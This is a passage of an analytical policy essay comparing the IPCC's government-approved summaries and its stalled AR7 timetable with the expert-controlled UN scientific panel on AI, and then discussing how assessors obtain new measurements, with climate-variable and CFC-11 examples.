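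This is good evidence that governments do not routinely shorten the summaries, but it is less informative about whether they weaken them. If delegates delete 500 words from a 10,000-word draft and add 3,000, the summary grows by 25%, but the 500 words may have contained the most awkward finding. Delegates can also weaken a finding by adding a qualification, which makes the summary longer. Three of the four researchers had helped run the working group on impacts in that assessment, one as co-chair, so they knew the process well but were partly evaluating their own work.

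The exceptions matter more for the displacement claim. In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary on mitigation. The draft included figures that grouped countries by the World Bank's income categories. They showed that emissions from upper-middle-income countries, including China and Brazil, had grown quickly and by 2010 roughly matched those of high-income countries. Several emerging economies objected, and the figures were removed from the summary.

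The objections came while governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. The existing climate treaty still used a 1992 list of industrialised countries that were supposed to lead in cutting emissions. Saudi Arabia and South Korea were not on that list, although the World Bank classed both as high-income. A figure that grouped countries by current income might have helped someone argue for a new list that included them.

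In July 2014, *Science* published three commentaries on the episode by people who had worked on the report. One, *Getting serious about categorizing countries* (David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi), argues that the summary lost important information and that researchers should develop better ways of grouping countries. Another, *Political implications of data presentation* (Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha), argues that no grouping is neutral and that authors should consider the political effects of a figure before they draw it. For example, total emissions by income group draw attention to growth in places like China, while emissions per person draw attention to the gap between rich and poor countries. The full report put median emissions per person at 13 tonnes a year in high-income countries and 1.4 tonnes in low-income ones.

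Ottmar Edenhofer, who had co-chaired the working group, and Jan Minx defended the approval process in *Mapmakers and navigators, facts and values* (2014). They compared scientists to mapmakers and governments to navigators, who need to agree on what the map should show. The missing figures remained in the report's technical summary and chapters, which governments had not edited.

Dubash and his co-authors are right that the choice of grouping can favour one side, but that is a reason to add a second figure rather than delete the first. The deletion is troubling for a body that collects data because the figures needed very little judgement. The World Bank publishes its income categories, and two competent people with the same emissions data would have drawn much the same charts. Governments removed the figures anyway because of how others might use them.

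Governments cut even more from the section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter it summarized, wrote in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014) that they had deleted almost 75% of the section's text, including most of the explanations and examples. He suggested calling the result a "Summary by Policymakers" rather than a "Summary for Policymakers."

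### What agreement is worth

The main argument for letting governments approve the text is that they will find it harder to disown later. The best evidence comes from the first "global stocktake", a review of progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. In March 2023 governments approved the summary of the IPCC's sixth synthesis report. That December in Dubai, the stocktake decision repeated the summary's finding that limiting warming to 1.5 °C would require cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035, compared with 2019. Oil exporters accepted those numbers, which they might not have done if a university had produced them.

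Governments sometimes contest an IPCC report even after approving its summary. In October 2018 they approved the summary of a special report on 1.5 °C of warming. Two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the UN climate talks "welcome" the report and would only agree to "note" it. The US had already said that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings.

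An approved summary is therefore useful to governments that want stronger climate action if it is published before the decision they hope to influence, so governments on both sides have a reason to care about the publication date.

### The dispute over the timetable

The second stocktake is due to end at the COP33 climate summit in late 2028. Keating's *Q&A* (2026) reports that in January 2024 governments agreed to publish the next synthesis report in 2029, but did not agree when to publish the three main reports before it. They have now failed six times to settle those dates. After the fourth failure, Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025) reported "fraught deliberations" over matters that were once routine.

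In Addis Ababa in October 2026, governments narrowed the choice to four timetables (Bomzan 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). The table also includes an earlier suggestion from Antigua and Barbuda. Experts examine the evidence in the technical part of the stocktake, which ends in June 2028.

| Timetable | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation | Ready by June 2028 | Ready for COP33 |
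|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antigua and Barbuda's suggestion | February 2028 | March 2028 | April 2028 | 3 | 3 |
| Working group co-chairs' revised plan | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | 1 | 3 |
| Variant with an earlier start | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | 1 | 3 |
| Middle option | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | 1 | 2 |
| Plan drawn from Saudi and Indian submissions | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | 1 | 1 |

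Under each of the four remaining timetables, only the physical science report would reach the stocktake's experts by June. The dispute is about whether ministers will also have the reports on impacts and mitigation when they meet at COP33.

Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports in 2028, while Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted that schedule, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026). In Bangkok in March 2026, the Netherlands said that publishing after the stocktake would "significantly lower" the reports' relevance to policy. The Cook Islands thought the co-chairs' plan left enough time for review, and countries including Australia and Vanuatu agreed, according to *IPCC* (Carbon Brief, 2026).

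The other side mostly cites fairness and workload. India told the Addis Ababa session that it wanted scientists from developing countries to participate meaningfully, and that the IPCC's work was about more than monitoring particular climate negotiations. Saudi Arabia complained that reviews overlapped and approval sessions were too close together. Russia wanted more time for authors and reviewers, and Kenya wanted developing countries to be adequately represented.

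These complaints have some basis. The IPCC chose its authors in August 2025, which gives the physical science group two years and nine months to finish by May 2028. The same group had about three years and four months in the previous cycle, including a pandemic delay. The three reports of that cycle came out over eight months, compared with four months under the co-chairs' plan. Small delegations also struggle with long meetings. *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal* (Varadhan, 2026) reports that the Addis Ababa session overran and that many delegates from the poorest countries and small islands had to leave before the end.

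But many of the countries with the smallest delegations want the faster timetable. Bill Hare, who runs the research group Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that the faster timetable had majority support across regions and levels of development, including among the least developed countries. Saudi Arabia and Russia earn a great deal from oil and gas, so a late mitigation report may suit them for reasons they have not given, but Kenya has no such interest. The published positions don't show how much of the opposition is sincere, and this probably differs by country.

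### Money as a bargaining tool

The timetable dispute spread to the budget, since holding more meetings in 2027 would raise that year's costs. In Lima in October 2025, Saudi Arabia objected even to "noting" the forecast budgets for 2027 and 2028, because it thought this would prejudge the timetable. The IPCC's legal officer advised that noting them did not require consensus. Delegates still debated the point at length before agreeing on a footnote, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27–30 October 2025* (2025).

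The IPCC also expected a deficit of 1.7 million Swiss francs in 2025, and voluntary contributions from governments were falling. WMO, which had its own financial problems, wanted the IPCC to pay 300,000 francs a year for administrative help that WMO had been providing free. The IPCC put off deciding whether to pay.

In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia warned that delaying the timetable again could leave the IPCC without a budget, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026). Governments also could not approve the minutes of three earlier sessions. Germany and France wanted the minutes to name the countries that spoke. Saudi Arabia opposed counting how many speakers had backed each position, and India said the numbers did not matter because the IPCC decides by consensus.

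The warning about the budget proved correct in October. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the Addis Ababa session on its last evening with neither a timetable nor a budget, which he called a "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Fabrice Lambert, a delegate from Chile, explained that without an agreed budget the secretariat could not spend even the funds it had, including on meetings of authors.

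Governments resumed the session online from 1 to 3 December and agreed a budget for 2027 early the next morning. In a statement on 4 December, the IPCC said it could continue work on all its planned reports, but that governments had deferred the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the statement "optimistic" and even "misleading", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). He said the work could continue "but under very difficult conditions".

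Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December session describes the budget as partial, and Skea called it a "severe compromise". More than 30 African countries had warned that poor internet connections and electricity supplies would make an online meeting hard to join. A negotiator from Chad said fewer than 10 African countries managed to take part.

Deferring the timetable helps the countries that want later reports. Skea had said in April that publishing all three reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. If he was right, those countries have already got much of what they wanted. They did not have to win an argument or a vote, because under a consensus rule a government can delay a decision by continuing to disagree.

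The United States put pressure on the IPCC by withdrawing from it. In February 2025 US officials did not attend the IPCC meeting in Hangzhou, and NASA ended its support for the staff of the mitigation working group. In January 2026 the US announced that it would leave the IPCC altogether. American scientists can still write chapters, because authors serve as individuals. But a country outside the IPCC cannot block a budget or a sentence in a report, so the US gave up a power that Saudi Arabia has used effectively.

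### Observations or their meaning

How far this history supports either claim depends on whether governments were disputing the measurements or the conclusions others might draw from them. In the timetable dispute, the report closest to the observations is the least controversial. The four remaining options all put the physical science report in April or May 2028, while the dates for the mitigation report differ by up to ten months. According to Bomzan, the reasons given by India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kenya concern time, participation and the purpose of the reports. Even talks on climate observation can involve disputes about other matters. In Bonn in June 2026, the UN's agenda item on research and systematic observation was highly contentious, and Chatterjee (2026), in *Controversy over ‘science and equity’ at Bonn climate talks*, criticised the outcome for leaving out equity.

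A draft of the IPCC's 2013 summary on physical science said that warming had slowed since 1998. Germany and Belgium objected to this description but did not question the thermometer readings. According to the Associated Press, Germany wanted to delete the reference to a slowdown because 15 years was too short a period to be meaningful, and Belgium objected to starting from 1998, an unusually hot year.

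The approved summary kept the comparison. It gave a warming rate of 0.05 °C per decade for 1998 to 2012, compared with 0.12 °C since 1951, and noted that the shorter period began with a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific that raises global temperatures. A footnote gave the rates for other 15-year periods. The rate for the period starting in 1996 was 0.14 °C per decade, almost three times the rate for the one starting in 1998.

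The footnote was a better solution than the deletion in Berlin a year later, because it let readers see how much the result depended on the starting year. A data body for AI would face similar choices when reporting how quickly incidents were rising or test scores were improving. If it published the full series and the results for several starting dates, a government would gain less by arguing over any one date.

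The clearest exception involves the United States. In July 2025 its Department of Energy published a review of climate science by five researchers known for criticising mainstream findings. Most of the review was about interpretation, such as how much warming to expect and how much harm it would do. But it also discussed the quality of the temperature record, specifically whether the growth of cities around weather stations had exaggerated the measured warming. The administration was also trying to cut climate observations at the time, so separating WMO from the IPCC did not limit its hostility to the IPCC.

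The other countries' behavior moderately supports the insulation claim. Saudi Arabia and its allies have held up the IPCC's timetable for almost three years, and there is no sign that they have withheld weather observations as leverage, though that may be simply because they need the forecasts. The figures that governments removed from the summary in Berlin also remained available elsewhere, so anyone could still use them in the argument over who should cut emissions.

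The evidence for displacement is stronger in one respect, because the IPCC has had all the problems that displacement would produce: a contested appointment, long disputes over wording, and summaries that left out findings from the experts' drafts. But separating assessment from data collection may not have caused them. The IPCC's rules let any member object to every sentence and to the budget. A single body that also collected its own data under those rules would be just as easy to obstruct, and it would have to stop collecting data whenever its members failed to agree on a budget.

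## The UN's AI panel: experts who assess but do not measure

Forty experts write the reports of the UN's scientific panel on AI, and no government approves the wording. The IPCC's rule that governments must approve wording has caused much of the trouble there. Like the IPCC, the AI panel assesses existing research and does no monitoring of its own.

The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 without a vote. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. They must produce one summary report a year, which should help governments make policy without telling them what to choose. They may add shorter briefs on topics of their choice. The mandate excludes military uses of AI, so the panel cannot cover autonomous weapons.

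The members present their annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Governments can give the co-chairs their views in the Assembly up to twice a year, but the panel decides whether to change anything.

### The negotiations over control

Developing countries had wanted something much closer to the IPCC. In March 2025 their main negotiating bloc, the Group of 77 (2025), proposed a plenary of government representatives and leaders elected by member states. Independent scientists would carry out the assessments in working groups. The bloc argued that the panel needed political legitimacy as well as scientific credibility. Tony Oweke, the bloc's former negotiator on AI, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

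The early drafts gave governments much of what the bloc wanted, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* and *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. Later drafts removed most of it.

| Text | Who would choose the experts | Standing role for governments |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The Secretary-General appoints 20 | The Assembly elects a 40-member advisory committee that contributes to reports |
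| May 2025 | A committee of 20, half of them elected by governments, appoints 40 | A "Plenary on AI" meets twice a year and gives the panel its input |
| Early June 2025 | The Secretary-General recommends 40, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominations, and the Assembly appoints them | One discussion a year in the Assembly |
| July 2025 | The same, with no mention of governments' nominations | Up to two discussions a year |
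| August 2025, adopted | The same, with "due consideration" restored | Up to two discussions a year |

After the plenary was dropped, the developing countries said they could not support the draft, according to Global Partners Digital (2025). Iran insisted that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", as Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* reported. The phrase about governments' nominations is missing from the July draft published by the UN (2025) but appears in the final text, so restoring it was probably one of the concessions needed for agreement. The final text also has stricter rules on conflicts of interest, requiring candidates to disclose their interests, which the early June draft only encouraged.

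The resolution contains no rules for preparing a report, reviewing it, or settling disagreements between members. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed rules and adopted a vague text to get a deal. The UN panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs are left to decide these matters, whereas a plenary of governments decides them at the IPCC. Oweke adds that most of the forty experts are unfamiliar with how the UN works.

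Governments were also wary of the UN, whose agencies compete for shrinking funds. Oweke writes that governments did not want to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from the UN's telecommunications agency and UNESCO. According to the UN's *FAQ*, the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. Three people from the United Nations University helped with the drafting and answered to the panel on content.

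Even so, the panel's first report suggests a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for permanent talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. It also says that a global AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help poorer countries. Both may be good ideas, but the suggestions are less convincing coming from a UN panel with a UN secretariat.

### Choosing the forty

An open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). The Secretary-General put forward 40 names. The resolution allows no more than two members of the same nationality, and only the United States, China and Germany have two.

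On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed all 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States, which had requested the vote, and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. She also told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition, though the panel has no power to regulate. The two American experts took their seats despite their government's objection.

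Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. It could not vote against him alone, because the Assembly voted on the whole list. Voting this way makes it harder for governments to reject individual scientists, as they did when they replaced the IPCC's chair in 2002. It also means that a poor candidate can be approved because the other 39 are good.

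Britain voted for the list and asked the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they decided.

### What the panel could and could not verify

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. Its central warning is that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) also discusses the weakness of its own evidence at length.

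Much of that weakness concerns access. Companies largely design their own safety tests, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share, apart from some disclosures required by law. Some models may have memorised the answers to public tests, and many tests are now too easy to distinguish between very good models. Researchers can instead study how systems behave after release, but companies have no common standard for analysing usage without exposing users' private data. Nobody can monitor models that people download and run on their own machines.

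The panel lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. They include productivity, jobs, AI's environmental impact, and how much AI helps terrorists or other private groups make biological weapons. Another is whether AI regulation works. The panel has counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, but few come with any measurement of their effects.

The panel notes that EU law will require reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, and that the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep incident databases. It says that expanding such databases would follow the practice of other industries where accidents can be very serious, but it does not call for a shared international database. It is firmer about economic data, and expects the effects of AI on work and wages to remain hard to measure without better national statistics and more access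 to developers' figures.

The panel's evidence on jobs is hard to interpret without common data. One study found that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others. A Danish study found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel treats the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. It may be right, but the American figure is for one age group and the report gives the Danish result for workers in general, so the difference could come partly from what the researchers measured. A body that collected the same data for the same age groups in both countries could show how much of the difference was real.

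The panel relied heavily on one private research group, Epoch AI, for data on AI itself. Three of the report's six figures use Epoch's data on test scores, the overall pace of progress, and company spending and revenue. Epoch is in effect already doing part of a data body's job, but it has no duty to continue, and no government or company has to answer its questions.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel warns against developers' self-assessment and then relies on evidence from developers and groups close to them, without explaining how it corrects for this. The criticism is fair for some passages. For example, the page on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview cites the company's own announcement and an article by Mozilla, which used the model to find flaws in its Firefox browser. The criticism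 is less fair for the estimate by METR, an independent testing group, that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months.

The report also shows signs of haste. One passage says that 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States. A note under a chart gives the US share as close to 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, but the first figure leaves out small and secret clusters. The summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The chapter behind it gives the figure as roughly 60%, compared with 1940, and only for the United States.

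Outside review might have caught both slips. Only experts take part in the first review of an IPCC draft, so a panel can have its work checked without letting governments approve it. The UN panel says it will now consult outside experts more widely. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

### A second report with the same chair

Governments also don't control the final text of the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, also chairs the report. Around 30 countries nominated experts to an advisory group that commented on drafts, but Bengio and the writers had full discretion over the content. The UN panel describes its discretion over its own report in nearly the same words.

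The two reports therefore have similar strengths, and they are not independent. The UN panel cites the February report for several of its main points, including the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must either act before they have good evidence or wait until it may be too late. A minister who reads this in both reports has perhaps little more than one source for it.

The UN panel gives governments fewer ways than the IPCC does to influence a report while the experts are writing it. Governments' remaining opportunities come before or after the writing.

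| Point of influence | IPCC | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| People | Governments elect the leaders, who choose the authors | The Assembly votes on the Secretary-General's whole list |
| Questions | Governments agree the outline | The panel decides |
| Wording | Governments approve the summary line by line | The panel decides |
| Record of comments | Published with the authors' replies | None published with the July report |
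| Money | Governments must agree the budget by consensus | Voluntary donations |
| Survival | No scheduled decision | The Assembly may reconsider the mandate at a review planned for 2027 |

### Industry ties and donors

Because governments do not control the text, much of the argument has been about who the experts are and who pays for their work. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies, some of which have been accused of suppressing unwelcome research by their own staff. During the negotiations, governments had largely agreed to keep the industry's influence out, though they disagreed about their own.

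A few company scientists could help the panel because they know how firms build and test models and can warn colleagues when a published score is misleading. But the panel's job is to assess existing research, so they cannot put what they know from confidential work into a report. In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a compromise in which the main committee would have nobody with direct ties to industry or government, but each working group could include up to three experts with industry ties. This could have given the panel most of the expertise without giving company employees a say over the final text.

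Candidates must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and members must keep the information up to date. The resolution does not require anyone to publish these disclosures. Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the report. They contrast this with the European Medicines Agency, which puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

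In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. The headline attributes the word "conflicts" to the UN, but the word can mean anything from a properly declared shareholding to serious bias. The UN's documents confirm only part of the allegation. The July report acknowledges four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund that Tucker and colleagues describe as rooted in technology-sector wealth.

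Taking the money broke no rule, because the resolution encourages companies and foundations to contribute as long as the contributions are public. The documents do not show that a donor changed a finding. But the report gives no amounts or conditions, so a reader cannot tell whether the fund paid for a few plane tickets or half the secretariat. Such ties are hard to avoid in this field. Tech Policy Press, which published the critique by Tucker and colleagues, has also received Omidyar money and discloses this under the article.

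The shortage of guaranteed funds gives donors some influence even if they never ask for anything. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General is to support the panel within existing resources, and the secretariat acknowledges that the panel could not have done its work without the four donors. No single government can block the panel's budget the way Saudi Arabia could at the IPCC, but a handful could stop paying. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooling contributions so that nobody can link a donor to a particular piece of work.

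### Arguing over a definition

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the panel's description of AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". He notes that the OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD removed both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act restored "designed to operate" in 2024, but the UN panel left it out again, along with any mention of objectives. Salvaggio thinks this wording hides the people who build AI, and that laws based on it may do the same. He blames the wording partly on Bengio's concern about systems that act in ways their designers did not expect.

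The definition matters less inside the report than Salvaggio suggests. Elsewhere the panel names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm, as he acknowledges, and notes that private firms make many of the important choices about safeguards and release. His worry that others will copy the definition is stronger. A data body that built an incident form around systems that "perceive, learn and act" might ask what the system did but not who set its goals.

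Government approval would not necessarily have produced a better definition. The OECD, an organisation of governments, removed "human-defined" from its text more than two years before the panel first met. With an approval step, delegates might have argued about the definition before publication, instead of columnists arguing about it afterwards.

Tucker and colleagues raise a similar problem about the report's priorities. They think it gives too much prominence to the most advanced models and to catastrophe, and too little to the everyday harms of existing systems. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent panel members. The report does cover discrimination, child abuse images, and languages that AI serves badly, so the complaint is about emphasis. Outsiders cannot judge it properly because the panel has not explained how it chose and ranked its topics.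 At the IPCC, governments would have argued over these priorities when they agreed on the outline.

### Independence and its price

The arguments for keeping governments out of the text are strong. The panel produced a report in four months, while the IPCC's members have been unable to agree for almost three years on when their next reports should come out. No single objector could stop the panel's report. The United States opposed the panel's creation in its present form, lost the vote, and had no further chance to delay the work. Under IPCC rules, it could have contested every sentence on the concentration of computing power, and China might have joined it.

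Experts who control their own text can also publish findings that diplomats would resist. The panel warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture". It also says most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models. Governments might eventually have accepted these statements, but probably with several qualifications.

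Independence is especially valuable for countries with little expertise. According to Euronews, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would let all countries take part "on an equal footing". A small country gains little from the right to edit a summary if larger delegations can outlast it in negotiations, as happened to many of the poorest countries at the IPCC's session in Addis Ababa.

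The panel's independence from governments may lead them to ignore its report. Oweke argues that complete isolation from governments can make scientific findings irrelevant to policymakers, who trust institutions that respond to their priorities. The 2023 stocktake supports his argument, since oil exporters there accepted figures they had already approved in an IPCC summary. No government has endorsed any sentence of the UN panel's report, which states that it does not represent the views of the UN or of any government.

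An expert panel can also get governments' attention without having them approve its reports. It can let them suggest questions, comment on drafts in writing and receive a public answer to each comment, while the experts make the final decisions. The UN panel has moved a little in this direction by promising to take account of the Global Dialogue and offering to take on new tasks from member states. If it takes on such tasks, it should publish the requests.

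Publishing them would also fix the panel's lack of a public record of political pressure. Pressure on the IPCC is recorded in published comments and reporters' accounts of its sessions, so anyone can find out about the income-group figures deleted in Berlin. If an official telephoned a member of the UN panel to complain about a paragraph, there would be no such record. Members have promised not to take instructions from any government, but they might soften a passage on their own to avoid trouble.

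The July report describes robocalls that used a cloned voice of "a sitting Head of State" to discourage people from voting in a primary election. The voice was Joe Biden's, and the calls went to New Hampshire voters in January 2024, as newspapers around the world reported. The panel may have left out his name because of UN style, because the example did not need it, or because it was wary of offending a powerful member state. Outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the drafts and comments.

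### An early test of displacement

The evidence so far is one preliminary report and the panel's judgement on the breach of Hugging Face. It partly fits the displacement claim, because once governments could not edit the text, the arguments were about appointments, donors, definitions and priorities. But most of the critics after publication were researchers and journalists, who would have criticised a government-approved report too. The American and Ukrainian objections came in February, before the panel had written anything, so they cannot have been reactions to its findings.

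The displacement claim is also about pressure that would otherwise have fallen on whoever collects the data, but the panel has no dedicated data body behind it. Its figures come from companies, universities, the OECD and groups such as Epoch AI. There is no official count of computing power for a government to attack if it dislikes the panel's account, or for the panel to cite in its defence. Critics can always reply that the figures are incomplete, which is true at present.

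The panel's next annual report will be a better test. It is due in time for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, and the Assembly may decide the panel's future during a review planned for the same year. Governments cannot change the report's wording, but the review will give them a chance to change the panel's mandate, and the members will know this while they are writing.

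## How assessors get the measurements they need

When data collection is separate from risk assessment, a panel that finds a gap in the evidence has to ask another institution for a new measurement, and that institution may refuse or take years. The UN's AI panel, for example, can report that nobody has run an important test but cannot commission one.

The assessors identify a missing measurement, someone turns it into a request, the data body decides whether to accept the request, someone makes the measurement, and the assessors use it in their next report. If the data body refuses or there isn't enough money, the next report will have the same gap.

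### Rain gauges and essential climate variables

In its sixth assessment, the IPCC could say little about rainfall trends in parts of Africa because it had too little data. Aida Diongue-Niang of Senegal described this gap at a meeting on observations during the UN climate talks in November 2025, according to UNFCCC's *Earth Information Day 2025* (2026). The Global Climate Observing System (GCOS) reports such gaps to governments at the talks and suggests ways to fill them. GCOS has no rain gauges of its own, so the countries concerned and their funders decide whether to fill the gaps.

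A UN fund for basic weather observations began work in 2022. By November 2025 more than 100 countries had asked it for help, but only 18 had reached the stage of investing in equipment. A gauge that starts recording in 2026 will have about two years of data when the IPCC's next physical science report comes out in spring 2028, but a rainfall trend takes decades to establish. Old records could fill part of the gap, but Thelma Krug, who chairs GCOS, told the meeting that access to historical data was also a problem.

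GCOS keeps a list of essential climate variables, such as sea level, glaciers and soil moisture, to decide which kinds of measurement matter most. It drew up the first set in the late 1990s, and the list has since grown to 55, according to GCOS's *ECV Rationalization*. Being on the list doesn't itself bring funding, but governments and space agencies use the list as a guide when deciding what to fund.

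A group of experts proposes a new variable, often with help from one of GCOS's three panels, which cover the atmosphere, the oceans and the land. The panel considers whether the measurement is feasible, cost-effective and relevant, and the GCOS Steering Committee decides. Thorne's *GCOS ECV Rationalization* explains that this was only custom for about twenty years, and describes a new formal process with a proposal template and an evaluation timetable. The sister programme for the oceans wrote down its own process in January 2024, which allows at least two months for public review and up to six more for the experts' evaluation (GOOS, 2024).

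The decision to add a measurement can be fairly quick. In March 2020, permafrost researchers sent GCOS a revised proposal to track the speed of rock glaciers, which are masses of ice and rubble that creep downhill. GCOS added the measurement in 2022, according to ESA's *Rock Glacier Velocity Working Group kicks off*. But two years later, researchers were still comparing ways to produce it.

It took longer to turn research on terrestrial water storage, the total amount of water on and under the land, into a regular data service that somebody had agreed to maintain. Satellites have tracked this variable since 2002 through tiny changes in gravity. European researchers began preparing a regular service in 2015, and GCOS put the variable on its list in 2022. The EU's climate service started supplying the data routinely on 7 April 2026, according to IAG's *Global Terrestrial Water Storage Anomaly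 Dataset Now Operationally Available via Copernicus* (2026). Scientists could use the satellite readings in their papers throughout those years, so the IPCC did not have to wait for the service.

GCOS is now reviewing the whole list. The proposed version has 41 variables, according to the ocean panel (OOPC), and will take effect only with GCOS's next plan. The GCOS website lists that plan for 2028, but Krug said GCOS was speeding up its work to finish in 2027, the last year it can operate without new money.

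The draft list that Thorne presented in 2024 dropped human emissions of greenhouse gases and human water use. There may be a good scientific reason, since emissions cause climate change but are not a feature of the climate itself. Other programmes, including WMO's Greenhouse Gas Watch, would still estimate emissions. But emissions are politically sensitive, so GCOS should explain the change carefully.

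### A banned gas over the Pacific

The return path worked much better for the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects it, required countries to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used mainly in insulating foam, by 2010. Countries report their own production to the UN, and the total they reported was close to zero from 2006 onward.

NOAA kept measuring CFC-11 at remote sites around the world. Its concentration fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, but then the decline slowed by about half. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000 tonnes, or 25%.

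The decline in CFC-11 could have slowed for reasons other than new production. Changes in air circulation can affect how quickly the upper atmosphere destroys the gas, and old foam can leak it when builders demolish a house. The team's models suggested that circulation might explain up to half of the apparent increase in emissions, but it could not explain why the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%. Old foam could be responsible only if the share of its stored gas that leaks each year had doubled in 15 years, which the team thought improbable. After 2012, autumn readings of CFC-11 at Mauna Loa also began to rise and fall together with those of other industrial gases from eastern Asia. The most likely explanation was unreported new production.

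In 2019 Matt Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues used stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma to trace at least 40 to 60% of the unexpected emissions to eastern China, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). They could not locate the rest because too few stations were close enough to other possible sources.

China could not have withheld this evidence. CFC-11 survives in the air for decades and spreads around the world, and the stations that recorded the plumes were downwind in other countries. Two global networks, NOAA's and one called AGAGE, also measured the gas independently.

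Air samples cannot show which factory released a gas. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, surveyed Chinese foam companies, and more than 85% confirmed using CFC-11, according to its *Unexpected CFC-11 Emissions*. China introduced several nationwide measures against the gas, but the group said official enforcement data still did not explain the scale of the emissions.

In November 2018 the treaty's members asked its Scientific Assessment Panel for a special report on CFC-11. The panel delayed publication from late 2020 to early 2021 to include two new papers. Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021), in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, found that global emissions had dropped from about 70,000 tonnes in 2018 to about 52,000 in 2019. A decline in eastern China accounted for roughly 60% of the drop, with wide uncertainty. They estimated that the episode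 would delay the ozone layer's global recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Emissions begin to rise |
| November 2017 | Montzka and colleagues submit their paper |
| May 2018 | The paper appears |
| November 2018 | Governments request a special report |
| 2019 | Rigby and colleagues point to eastern China, and emissions fall |
| Early 2021 | The panel publishes its special report |

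The emissions fell before the special report came out, so the report cannot have caused the fall. UNEP credits a swift response by governments. That explanation fits the timing, and the published measurements had given governments a reason to act. The panel contributed by checking the evidence, ruling out old foam as the cause of the rise and estimating the damage.

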